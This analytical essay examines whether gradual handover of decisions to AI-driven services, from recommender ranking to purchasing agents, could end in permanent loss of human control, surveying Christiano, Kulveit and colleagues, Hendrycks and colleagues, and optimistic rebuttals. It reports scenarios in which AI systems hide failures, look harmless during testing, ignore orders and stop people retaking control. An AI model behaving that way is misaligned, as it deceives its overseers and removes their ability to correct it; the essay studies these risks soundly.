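# Gradually handing decisions to AI-driven internet services, and whether control can be taken back

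## What people hand over to internet services, and what control means

Delegating to an internet service means letting software make or shape a decision that a person would otherwise have made. Examples include a video app choosing the next clip, a map app choosing the route home, and an assistant comparing insurance policies and filling in the form. Most of these handovers are small, and people make most of them gladly. The dispute is over their combined effect. Some researchers fear that people, firms and states could hand over so much that in practice they could not take it back. Others expect people to correct course, or see the handover as a gain. Both camps talk about "control" but often mean different things by it, so it helps to follow one ordinary purchase closely.

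### From filtering to buying

A woman who needs shoes for walking to work opens the app of a shop that lists two million pairs. Before she sees any, the service removes those that are out of stock or not made in her size, along with those from sellers who have broken the shop's rules. She could hardly manage without this filter, but she cannot inspect it. If it removes a pair by mistake, nothing on her screen shows this.

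The service then ranks the remaining pairs. She can scroll to the four-hundredth pair, but she will look at perhaps twenty, so the ranking largely determines which ones she considers.

When she taps on a pair, the page opens with a colour, next-day delivery and a six-monthly order of new insoles already selected. She can change each of these defaults in a second, but if she just taps "order", she buys whatever the shop preselected. With a plain list, she would buy only what she selected herself.

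She may instead ask an assistant which pair will survive wet pavements, and get one name with three reasons. The service now supplies the reasons for choosing as well as the options. She judges the advice instead of the shoes, by asking whether it sounds right and whether the service has been right before.

At the top of the ladder, the service makes the purchase itself. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and accounts, with little supervision. The shopper's agent has her card number, address and order history, and it orders another pair when the old one reaches eighteen months. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an advanced assistant similarly, as an agent that plans and executes sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. The shopper still has a say, but only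 after the purchase, when she can return the pair.

People who let a service act for them still rely on services to filter and rank their options. An agent that buys shoes chooses from a filtered and ranked list, perhaps one that a different company ranked, so an engineer's choice about ranking can affect what gets delivered without any person checking it. Handing over more of a decision also doesn't make that decision more important. An agent that buys socks affects a person's life less than a filter on job advertisements does.

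People have always relied on others to help them choose. Brown (2026) points out in *Recommended Selves* that people pick restaurants, universities and even partners on others' recommendations, and usually find such advice a relief. Unlike a friend, a large platform shapes the choices of millions of people at once and records each response.

### How a recommender puts one item above another

Most of this ladder runs on recommender systems, which select and order items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) neutrally describes a recommender as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them to display. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) more bluntly describes the top-ranked items as those "most advantageous to a platform's goals". Both descriptions fit the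 same software, but they differ on whose goals it serves, which the technique itself does not determine.

A recommender system works in stages. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses fast, crude methods to cut possibly billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand. X (formerly Twitter) described how it does this when it published its ranking code (X, 2026). Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. For the rest, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns every post into a list of the same length, and the system fetches the posts whose lists best match the user's.

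Ranking comes next, and here the personal part of the work happens. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this user is to respond in each of several ways. X's list includes liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, lingering, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(response 1) + w₂ × P(response 2) + … + wₙ × P(response n)

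The operator gives positive weights to responses it wants and negative weights to those it doesn't. The items with the highest scores go to the top. Many systems then compare the top items with one another and re-rank them, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

Real formulas usually include more than predicted behaviour. In the simplified formula that Brown takes from Thorburn and colleagues, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. The estimated chance that an item is clickbait has a weight of minus 10, and the estimated chance that it is low-quality news has a weight of minus 7. These last two terms describe the item rather than what the user will do.

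A shoe shop can work with only three responses: the shopper clicks on a pair, buys it, or buys it and returns it. Suppose it gives a click a weight of 1, a purchase 10 and a return minus 5. All the figures below are invented.

| Pair | P(click) | P(buy) | P(buy and return) | Score with weights 1, 10, −5 | Score if a click weighs 3 | Score if a return weighs −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-edition trainer | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | **1.05** | 0.40 |
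| Cheap running shoe | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | **0.57** | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Sturdy walking shoe | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.69 | **0.48** |

With the first set of weights, the running shoe ranks first, with a score of 1 × 0.12 + 10 × 0.06 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.57. If a manager who wants people to browse for longer raises the weight of a click from 1 to 3, the flashy trainer moves from last place to first. If a colleague who wants to spend less on returns keeps the click weight at 1 and doubles the penalty for a return, the walking shoe ranks first. The shoes, the shopper and the model's predictions about her are the same in all three cases. Each change to the ranking came from changing one weight, which the shopper had no part in setting.

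Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that the people who define a recommender's metrics have considerable influence over what it does. The weights may be nearly the only place where anyone exercises that influence directly. X says that it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, and that a large model learns this from users' histories. Its engineers can still change how much weight a reply gets, but they cannot point to a line of code that favours angry posts or cat pictures.

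Twitter, now called X, has repeatedly changed how it ranks posts. In 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the code Twitter had released left out the ranking weights because the company adjusted them so often that it stored them separately. In August 2026 X added its working weights to the public code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that, under these weights, copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it. Two months after the release, Elon Musk, who controls the company, announced two more changes to the ranking. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

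Published weights are easy to misread. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post written with help from AI, analyzes the August code and puts the weights at 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and minus 234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and the formula doesn't count past likes. Many readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to affect the score. If a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the two terms are plus 0.025 and minus 0.023, which roughly cancel.

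The same analysis describes a real example similar to the shoe table. For original posts between two people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight of a reply, raising it from 5 to 20. This boosts a friend's post a good deal if the model predicts that the viewer is likely to reply, and very little otherwise. Somebody at X decided that conversation between acquaintances should count for more, and people's feeds changed as a result.

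In the last step, what users do with the current ranking becomes training data for the next model. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, call this a potentially endless feedback loop, because the recommender influences the choices that it is later trained on. If the running shoe sits at the top for a month, many shoppers will click on it partly because it is there. Unless the engineers correct for position, the retrained model will treat those clicks as evidence of demand for running shoes. The walking shoe, far down the list, gets almost no data in its favour. Operators can deliberately weaken this loop. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code can take one little-seen post by an author with fewer than a thousand followers and lift it to around fifteenth place in a feed, where it has some chance of getting responses.

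The data in this loop records behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, found it a waste of time that happened to catch his eye, watched it out of dislike, or looked up because his spouse was talking. The log records the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown argues that a system built on such signals cannot follow people's second-order desires, meaning the wants they endorse when they think about them. Surveys and explicit settings could supply some of the missing information, so it matters a good deal what those settings do.

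### Nominal and effective control

The shopper can uninstall the app, switch off personalised ranking if the shop offers that, or revoke the agent's access to her card. These options give her nominal control, which is the formal right or the technical means to overrule a system or switch it off. Effective control is the further ability to notice a bad decision, choose otherwise, and make that choice last without giving up too much.

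Each part of that definition can fail separately. She will not notice that the filter has dropped the best pair for her, since she has nothing to compare her screen with. She may notice that the agent is choosing expensive shoes but be unable to choose otherwise, because she no longer knows what a decent shoe costs or which shops sell one. Or she may pick a different pair, and six months later the agent goes back to the old brand because its records contain eight years of her buying it.

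People are also unreliable judges of how much control they have. Stray and colleagues distinguish feeling in control from being in control. Users may like a setting that does nothing, and may not notice the effects of one that changes a great deal.

X's published pipeline gives users both strong and weak forms of control, which look much alike on the screen. When a user blocks an account or mutes a word, the system removes the matching posts before it scores anything. Tapping "not interested" only feeds the model's predictions, and a post that the model predicts the user will reject loses points but may still rank high because of other parts of its score. Narayanan nevertheless saw some value in this weaker control, because the 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. A user who spent a little time rejecting posts could therefore improve the feed, despite having no formal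 right to set its order.

Publishing the formula helps users notice how a service ranks posts, but does less to help them change the ranking. A user who reads X's weights can work out why her feed is full of arguments, but she cannot edit them. The company told TechCrunch that its engineers would consider code changes from outsiders, which leaves the decision with the engineers (interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, August 2026). MySky, a feed tool for the social network Bluesky, goes further. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents it as a way for users to inspect the ranking and change it themselves. That gives users control over the weights if they make the effort. How many do is a separate question, which belongs with the evidence on how far people rely on recommendations.

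Control is different from alignment, although the two are often discussed together. Stray and colleagues describe alignment as making AI systems carry out the intentions of their designers and users even though nobody can specify the right action for every case. Gabriel and colleagues go further and require an assistant to respond properly to the competing claims of users, developers and society. For most purposes, it is enough to say that aligned AI reliably does what the people it serves want. Those people may not be its users, since a ranking that faithfully maximises a shop's profit is aligned with the shop. A shopper could also own an agent that is perfectly aligned with her but have almost no effective control over it. The agent would serve her well while it stayed aligned, but she would be badly placed to find out if it changed.

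### Three degrees of reversibility

People who argue about whether a handover can be reversed often talk past each other, because "can" covers at least three claims.

In the weakest sense, control means that reversal is formally possible. The settings page has a switch, the contract has a termination clause, or parliament could pass a law. This is true of almost any internet service, and it is little evidence that people could take back control in practice.

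A stronger claim is that a handover is reversible in practice, meaning that the people concerned would be able and willing to spend the money, time and effort needed to undo it. Money alone is rarely enough. If the shopper stops using her agent, she has to spend an evening relearning her size in different brands and comparing offers, which she can manage. A company that replaced its purchasing department with software ten years ago would have to find and train buyers, rebuild its links with suppliers and accept a bad season or two. Willingness matters as well as ability, because a firm may have the cash to rebuild the department and still reasonably judge that the result would not be worth it.

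The strongest claim is that people are likely to take decisions back. But people who could do so, and would accept the drawbacks if they considered it, may never consider it, because nothing prompts them or because each waits for the others to go first.

This last degree is easy to misjudge, because satisfied people also stay. If ten million people keep an agent for ten years and nobody dismisses it, that alone does not show that anyone is stuck. We would also need some evidence about whether they wanted to leave, and about whether they would notice and act if the agent began to serve them badly.

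Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it has become too hard, even if another state would be better. It can develop without anyone planning it. Leaving can gradually become harder as people lose skills they no longer use, or when the last independent shoe shop in town closes for lack of customers. A handover that is easy to undo in its first year may therefore be extremely hard to undo in its fifteenth.

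### A user, an organisation, humanity

It also matters who might be losing control. An individual user may lose control over what she reads or buys. Organisations may lose it too, such as a shoe retailer that reaches its customers only through one platform or a ministry that runs on a foreign company's software. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about humanity as a whole, which could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power.

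Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to another. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) classifies effects partly by the level at which researchers measure them. A recommender can widen the range of products each shopper buys while narrowing the range that shoppers buy as a group. If a hundred people each wear a different brand, and a recommender leads them all to switch to the same three brands, each person's range grows from one brand to three, while the group's range falls from a hundred to three.

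Road navigation follows the same pattern. Pedreschi and colleagues note that a route that makes sense for each driver can still produce chaos when the service sends too many drivers down it. The town has then lost some control over its traffic, even though each driver still controls her car and could turn off at the next junction.

The gap affects experiments too. Researchers usually measure what a service does to people by changing it for some users and comparing them with the rest. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that in a connected society the change also affects the comparison group, because its members respond to what the treated users do. Tests of leaving a service have a related limit. If researchers pay two hundred people to quit a social network for a month, they learn how hard it is to leave while everyone else stays, but not how hard it would be if everyone left together. Leaving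 together might be far easier, since friends would move as well, or far harder, if shops and public offices had come to depend on the network.

A state's control over a service also doesn't guarantee that individuals can control their own use of it. For example, a state may keep full power to break up a platform while a teenager who wants to leave it has no realistic way to do so.

Finally, control that one person loses often passes to another. When a shop's manager raises the weight of a click, he gains some of the control the shopper had over what she sees, but humans collectively have lost none. The change may be unjust, and it may concentrate power dangerously. To support the claim that humanity is losing control, however, the manager must be losing control too, for instance because he takes his prices, his stock and eventually his weights from systems whose output he has stopped checking.

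## The case that the handover ends in a permanent loss of control

A shop manager who stops checking his systems' output can lose control of the shop without anyone taking it from him. Writers have feared since the nineteenth century that the same could happen to whole societies. People might well hand over too much control, but the claim that they could then never take it back is much stronger and needs separate support.

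### From Butler to Bill Joy

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, described an early version of this fear in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper The Press in June 1863. He applied the theory of evolution to machines and predicted that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. He half-jokingly proposed destroying every machine at once. If readers thought that impossible, he wrote, this proved that "the mischief is already done".

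Butler's new idea was to treat an inability to turn back as evidence of lost control. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a society can depend on machines in general and still keep control over each of them. Britain in 1863 could not have given up all its machines without terrible losses, yet Parliament could still regulate factories.

Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined people who have lost the ability to live on the surface of the Earth. Each lives alone in a cell, where a worldwide Machine meets every need until it eventually stops. Forster added to Butler's picture that people lose the skills they would need to leave, and that most no longer want to. They fear first-hand experience, have forgotten that humans built the Machine, and put its needs above their own.

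By 1960 some machines could learn, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a draughts program that could outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Many people had dismissed Butler by arguing that a machine contains only what someone has put into it, so its owners can always step in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener replied that stepping in takes time. People may eventually understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though his brakes work. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. He showed how someone with a working off switch can still lack effective control, because he does not know in time that he should use it.

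Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, forced American newspapers to publish his manifesto in 1995. One passage reached a far wider public when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. According to the passage, people would let machines make one decision after another because the machines decided better, without ever choosing to give them power or having it seized. Eventually, the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for any human. Society would then depend on the machines, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". This gradual loss of control through individually sensible decisions was Kaczynski's addition. He also described an alternative in which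 a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else loses it.

The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's main concern was destructive self-replicating technology. In the essay, Joy also recounts putting his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. Hillis found that reassuring, although Forster's characters had also got used to the Machine.

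### Christiano's scenario

None of these writers explained in much detail why people would fail to correct the machines along the way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to do so in *What failure looks like* (2019).

He starts with trial and error. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. This method doesn't suit somebody who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it speeds up progress towards goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, more than progress towards goals they can't, such as reducing actual crime.

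People would respond by giving machines proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. When the shoe shop puts a weight on clicks, it is using them as a proxy for what its customers want. At first people would notice when a proxy went wrong and fix it, as the shop does when it raises the penalty for returns. Eventually, in Christiano's scenario, the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people need machines to make those as well. These machines also optimize for something measurable, such as fewer complaints from the public. They can achieve that by suppressing complaints or hiding failures, so people lose the information that would have led them to intervene.

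Christiano expects no clear moment of alarm. In his scenario, people get richer for a while, and educated observers disagree about whether things are going well. Popular movements push for reform but mostly aim at the wrong targets. A state that slows the handover falls behind economically and militarily.

The second half of the scenario is more violent. Training may happen to produce systems that seek influence. They would score well because good performance helps them gain influence, and testing might only teach them to look harmless. Society would come to rely on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together, and a war or cyberattack might then trigger that failure. There could also be a quiet version, in which military leaders discover that their control is only nominal when their automated forces ignore an order.

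Both halves assume that researchers fail to solve what Christiano calls intent alignment, meaning AI that tries to do what its operators want. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he considered a world that has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. He said people could not roll this back because they would have no other options and because the system could stop them. People may be able to build alternatives if they have the money and time, but neither will help them against a system that can stop them.

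### Six claims about whole societies

Christiano's scenario arises mainly because AI systems don't reliably do what their operators want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control even if they did. They assume that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Raymond Douglas told Woodhouse in *The Slow Way* that if AI gets capable enough, "there won't be anything that only humans can do". By October 2026, CBS News had brought the idea to a mass audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

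The argument consists of six claims, of which the first five serve as premises:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need less human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
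4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. Therefore, if the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

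Kulveit and colleagues call the last outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity would permanently lose its potential even if it survived. They call an economy or a state aligned if it broadly produces what people want. This differs from the alignment of a single AI system, which may follow its owner's instructions perfectly while the economy around it stops producing what people want.

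The second claim rests on a distinction between explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from what people do on purpose to steer an institution. Customers stop buying from a shop that treats them badly, and voters remove a government. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A government that has lost an election may want to stay in power by force, but it needs soldiers who will obey, officials who will turn up for work and taxpayers with income to tax. A sensible government takes into account that all these people could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate implicit alignment because we have never seen a society without it.

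The argument depends most on the third claim. Even if AI took over all the work, people would still have votes and money, so it is not obvious that they would lose their explicit influence too. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. On this view, votes have kept their force partly because states also needed voters for other reasons. They offer this as a plausible mechanism, but it can be only partly tested against history, because every past government has relied on human labour.

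Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute. Suppose people receive 60 of every 100 units of income in an economy, and AI then makes the economy twelve times as large. If people then receive 120 units out of 1,200, their income has doubled while their share has fallen from 60 to 10 percent. They are richer, but most spending serves purposes they did not choose. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might gladly accept it. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need, which could happen if machine-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Joy's essay quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec predicting almost this in a completely free market. Moravec expected people to have some time before it happened, because governments can tax robot industries and support people with the proceeds.

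The fifth claim is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could count on this defence for long. People might try to protect their economic position by using the state to tax or restrict AI, but companies that gain from replacing workers would have the motive and the money to influence the state. People might turn to culture instead, for example by shaming firms that dismiss their staff. The same companies could then pay to shape public opinion, and states could use AI to influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Each success would make the companies richer, so they could spend more on gaining further influence.

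Influence of this kind certainly exists, but it doesn't have to escalate without limit. Suppose that for each point of economic influence people lose, they also lose half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial economic loss of 1 then leads to further economic losses of 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, for a total of about 1.33. If each point lost in one area instead leads to a loss of 1.2 points in the other, the losses grow until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links but don't estimate how strong they are. They would also need to show that the companies' gains outweigh any backlash from voters.

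### Dependence that feeds on itself

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, reach a similar conclusion from the standpoint of national security. The paper describes control eroding in three stages.

In the first stage, called self-reinforcing dependence, AI systems write emails and do office work, then run projects, departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI just to keep up. People who try to supervise the systems mainly find that trade now moves faster than they can follow. Competition worsens the problem of speed that Wiener described, because a manager who chooses a slower machine, as Wiener's factory owner could have done, may now lose customers to a rival.

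In the next stage, irreversible entanglement, infrastructure and markets can no longer run without AI, and people have lost the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. In the final stage, governments hand authority over defence to AI, because a modern force without AI would lose to one that had it. People give up power through small decisions that each save time or money, without any machine seizing it.

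The power grid is a difficult case for this argument, because modern societies cannot live without electricity but still control the grid fairly well. They decide where to build power stations, which fuels to burn and what prices to allow. For dependence on AI to mean a loss of control, people would also have to lose the ability to understand and redirect the systems while they run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this because they think the systems will manage operations beyond any human's capacity. They give no data to support that expectation, though the argument depends on it more than on the disruption that switching the systems off would cause.

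The paper's own advice illustrates the competitive pressure it describes. It calls AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into military command "increasingly essential" to a state's strength. Although it recognizes that this may lead to a permanent loss of control, it still recommends that states proceed with care, on the grounds that a state that held back would be weaker than its rivals.

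### Six reasons why a handover might be hard to undo

These accounts combine several obstacles that work differently and call for different evidence.

Competition could make the handover hard to reverse, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A shoe retailer sells a pair for 100 and spends 95 on it. Software then takes over its purchasing and pricing, which lowers the cost to 87. Rivals do the same, and competition brings the price down to 92. If this retailer alone goes back to human buyers, its cost returns to 95 and it loses 3 on every pair. If all retailers go back together, the price can return to 100 and they all survive, though shoppers pay more. Evidence that firms or armies that give up AI lose to those that keep it would support this argument. The argument would be weaker if many of them gave up AI without much harm, or if a common rule removed the disadvantage and people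 followed it.

People also lose skills they stop using. An individual can often relearn from someone who still knows how, but a profession whose last practitioners have retired may have to rebuild its knowledge from books and records. To test this, researchers need to compare how well experienced users cope without the system with how they did before they adopted it, and measure how long they take to recover. A deficit would support the pessimists only if it lasted and regular practice could not prevent it.

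Network effects also keep users from leaving. A messaging service is worth more to each user when her friends are on it, so she may stay even though she and all her friends would rather be elsewhere. If many users would leave with others but not alone, that would be strong evidence of this effect. Network effects hold users only weakly if those who leave alone lose little, or if groups regularly manage to move together.

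Entangled infrastructure is an engineering problem. Hospitals, banks and delivery firms build their own systems on top of a service, so removing it breaks things that its owner may never have heard of. Long outages that spread from one sector to another would show how deep the dependence goes, but not that it is permanent. Evidence of permanence would have to come from planned replacements. If well-funded organisations repeatedly try to replace a service piece by piece and give up, the pessimists have a strong case. If most of them succeed after a few expensive years, the dependence is costly to end but not permanent.

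If a service changes what people want, they may be able to leave but no longer wish to. This is hard to study because a person who has come to like a service may have learned something about it, or the service may have shaped her preferences, and she could be equally satisfied in either case. Researchers could record what people want before they start using a system, randomly give only some of them access, and check whether the users' wishes move in a direction they had earlier said they would regret. They could then take the system away for some months. If the earlier wishes came back, the change would not be much of an obstacle to taking back control.

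Kulveit and colleagues add lost bargaining power to the reasons given in the older tradition. Workers can threaten to strike and soldiers can threaten not to fight, but neither threat works when nobody needs the people making it. States that live off oil are a partial comparison, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them are autocracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions may survive the loss of the incentive that helped create them. Following countries as automation reduces labour's share of income would give better evidence. If citizens' living standards and political influence fell with that share while their formal rights stayed the same, this would strongly support Kulveit and colleagues. If citizens kept both their living standards and their influence for decades, the third of the paper's six claims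 would look doubtful.

The remedies differ too. Laws and agreements can help with competition and network effects, where each person or firm stays because others do. Money and time can restore skills and replace infrastructure. Neither remedy helps much if people no longer want to leave or can no longer make those in charge act.

### From costly to irreversible

Butler, Kaczynski, and Hendrycks and colleagues all imagine somebody switching everything off at once, but people rarely end a dependence that way. A country that could not survive a month without its grid can still replace every power station over thirty years while keeping the power on. Even if a sudden shutdown would be disastrous, people have lost control for good only if a slow withdrawal would fail too.

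Competition could stop a country from taking back control. If each step puts it at a disadvantage, it may never take the next one, even though it could complete the process if its rivals did the same. This lock-in would last as long as the rivalry. The work needed to take back control might also grow faster than the country's capacity to do it, for instance if trained people retire faster than schools can replace them. The handover might then become irreversible in practice without anyone noticing when it happened.

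Neither of these is strictly permanent. Rivals sometimes sign treaties, and people have rebuilt lost industries. To argue that the loss of control would be permanent, the pessimists need something like the second reason in Christiano's interview, that somebody or something could stop people who tried to take control back. A reader commenting on *What failure looks like* thought Christiano's wording misled people into imagining a future without robot armies. The reader argued that any effective army would by then be robotic and humans could not defeat it.

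Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require AI systems to rebel, but it does have to explain who would stop people from taking back control. One answer consistent with their account is that companies and governments that no longer depended on people could use obedient AI to protect arrangements that benefit them. They also explain why this might last when past tyrannies did not. Every earlier system relied on people, so they kept some influence over it, and it eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs. A system that ran without people would lack that limit. This is the strongest argument for permanence in the literature, but it applies only once machines have replaced people almost completely, including in police forces and armies. Before that point, the evidence can show at most that reversal would be very expensive.

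The two versions of the work differ in how firmly they describe the loss as permanent. The conference paper, Kulveit and colleagues' *Position* (2025), warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, which leaves open whether reversal would be impossible in principle or only in practice. The summary on the authors' website calls the disempowerment "global and permanent".

### From a shopper to a society

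A second gap lies between everyday services and the fate of whole societies. A woman who lets an agent buy her shoes gives up some of her influence as a consumer, which is one of the explicit ways people steer an economy. If millions do the same, shoe companies may start trying to please the agents instead of the wearers. But she still has her job, pays taxes and votes. Her employer and government need her as much as before, so their implicit alignment is unchanged.

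Her purchases would lead to the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe only if machines also replaced people as workers, officials and soldiers, in most of the world at about the same time. Otherwise, a few countries that kept human institutions could serve as a refuge and an example. Christiano expects such countries to fall behind, so the spread from one society to all of them again depends on competition. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the intermediate stage. In it, a company's board overrules its AI advisers, and the share price plummets because the advisers had the better strategy. Officials want to change a public service but find they do not understand the systems that run it.

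Evidence about consumer services bears only partly on the larger hypothesis, because a society could lose control of its government even if its citizens could still delete any app. Studies of apps and agents can show whether people notice bad decisions, keep their skills and manage to stop using a service. If people did badly at this even with small decisions they could easily check, that would be a bad sign for larger ones.

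### How confident the authors are

Christiano describes his scenario as more realistic than the usual story of a sudden takeover, and says that none of its concerns are new. He does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but he finds it very plausible that this would happen by default. He warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control the least understood of the threats they discuss.

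Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and say that disempowerment "could plausibly" lead to human extinction. They say much more firmly that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't show that none is possible.

In a January 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, one of the co-authors wrote that the complete disempowerment and extinction of humanity is not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not". This rough estimate covers sudden takeovers by rogue AI as well as gradual disempowerment, with no separate figure for the gradual route. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but gives no figure. It says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from the risk that AI systems will seek power themselves.

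## The case that people can correct the handover, or gain from it

The gradual route is hard to separate from the risk that AI systems seek power, and it may not be a separate danger. Tom Davidson (2025) takes roughly this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Davidson thinks that the paper's most convincing scenarios need either AI that doesn't do what people want or a few people ending up with nearly all the power. He can imagine every human losing power even though researchers have solved alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

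Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Jan Kulveit replied in a comment that an AI is usually called aligned if it does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes without egregious mistakes. He thinks people could still lose control to such AI. If "aligned" instead means carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he accepts that the danger disappears, though almost by definition. Davidson used the first, weaker definition and still disagreed with Kulveit.

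His notes contain three independent arguments: people can fix a slow problem as it appears, control that most people lose will go to other people, and handing decisions to a better decision-maker may be a gain.

### Time to notice and respond

Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later. A gradual loss of power happens over years, in view of the people it affects. They will understand it better once it has begun, and they will have more capable AI to help them. In a coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, the danger may become obvious only when it is too late, and whoever is behind it will resist efforts to stop it. If gradual disempowerment left nobody with any power, everyone would have a reason to stop it.

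He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. The scenario requires systems that don't seize power but are misaligned enough to neglect people's interests for years. During those years, companies could assign alignment research to millions of AI systems that think more than a hundred times as fast as humans. Fairly well aligned systems would make their successors better aligned, and those would do the same for theirs. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, but that is the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Davidson admits that a middle state might persist, for example because nobody can specify what people would want on reflection.

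Good advice from AI should also help. An honest AI would warn a prime minister if her policy was going to make her lose her position, which would give her a selfish reason to change it. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would still lose power after such a warning. Everybody else would be warned too if they had such an adviser.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are optimistic for almost the opposite reason, which is that they don't expect AI to outgrow human supervision. Their case therefore doesn't rely on superhuman advisers. They argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. A machine working alone beats a person working with one in few tasks, such as chess, where human limits matter enough. When a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the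 fast part and people keep control of the whole. On this view, engineers routinely solve the problem of slow human reactions that worried Wiener.

Requiring a person to approve every action is only one way to control a system, and often a poor one, because either the person approves actions without really checking them or a competitor who skips the check wins. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor list many alternatives. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. A circuit breaker can stop it when some measure passes a limit. For example, a shop might halt its purchasing software once spending reaches twice the usual amount. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and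 then checking it, much as factory work came to consist largely of tending machines.

They expect companies to keep this control mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Competition can still push firms to cut corners, but regulation has stopped this before, for instance in American meatpacking, mining and aviation. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

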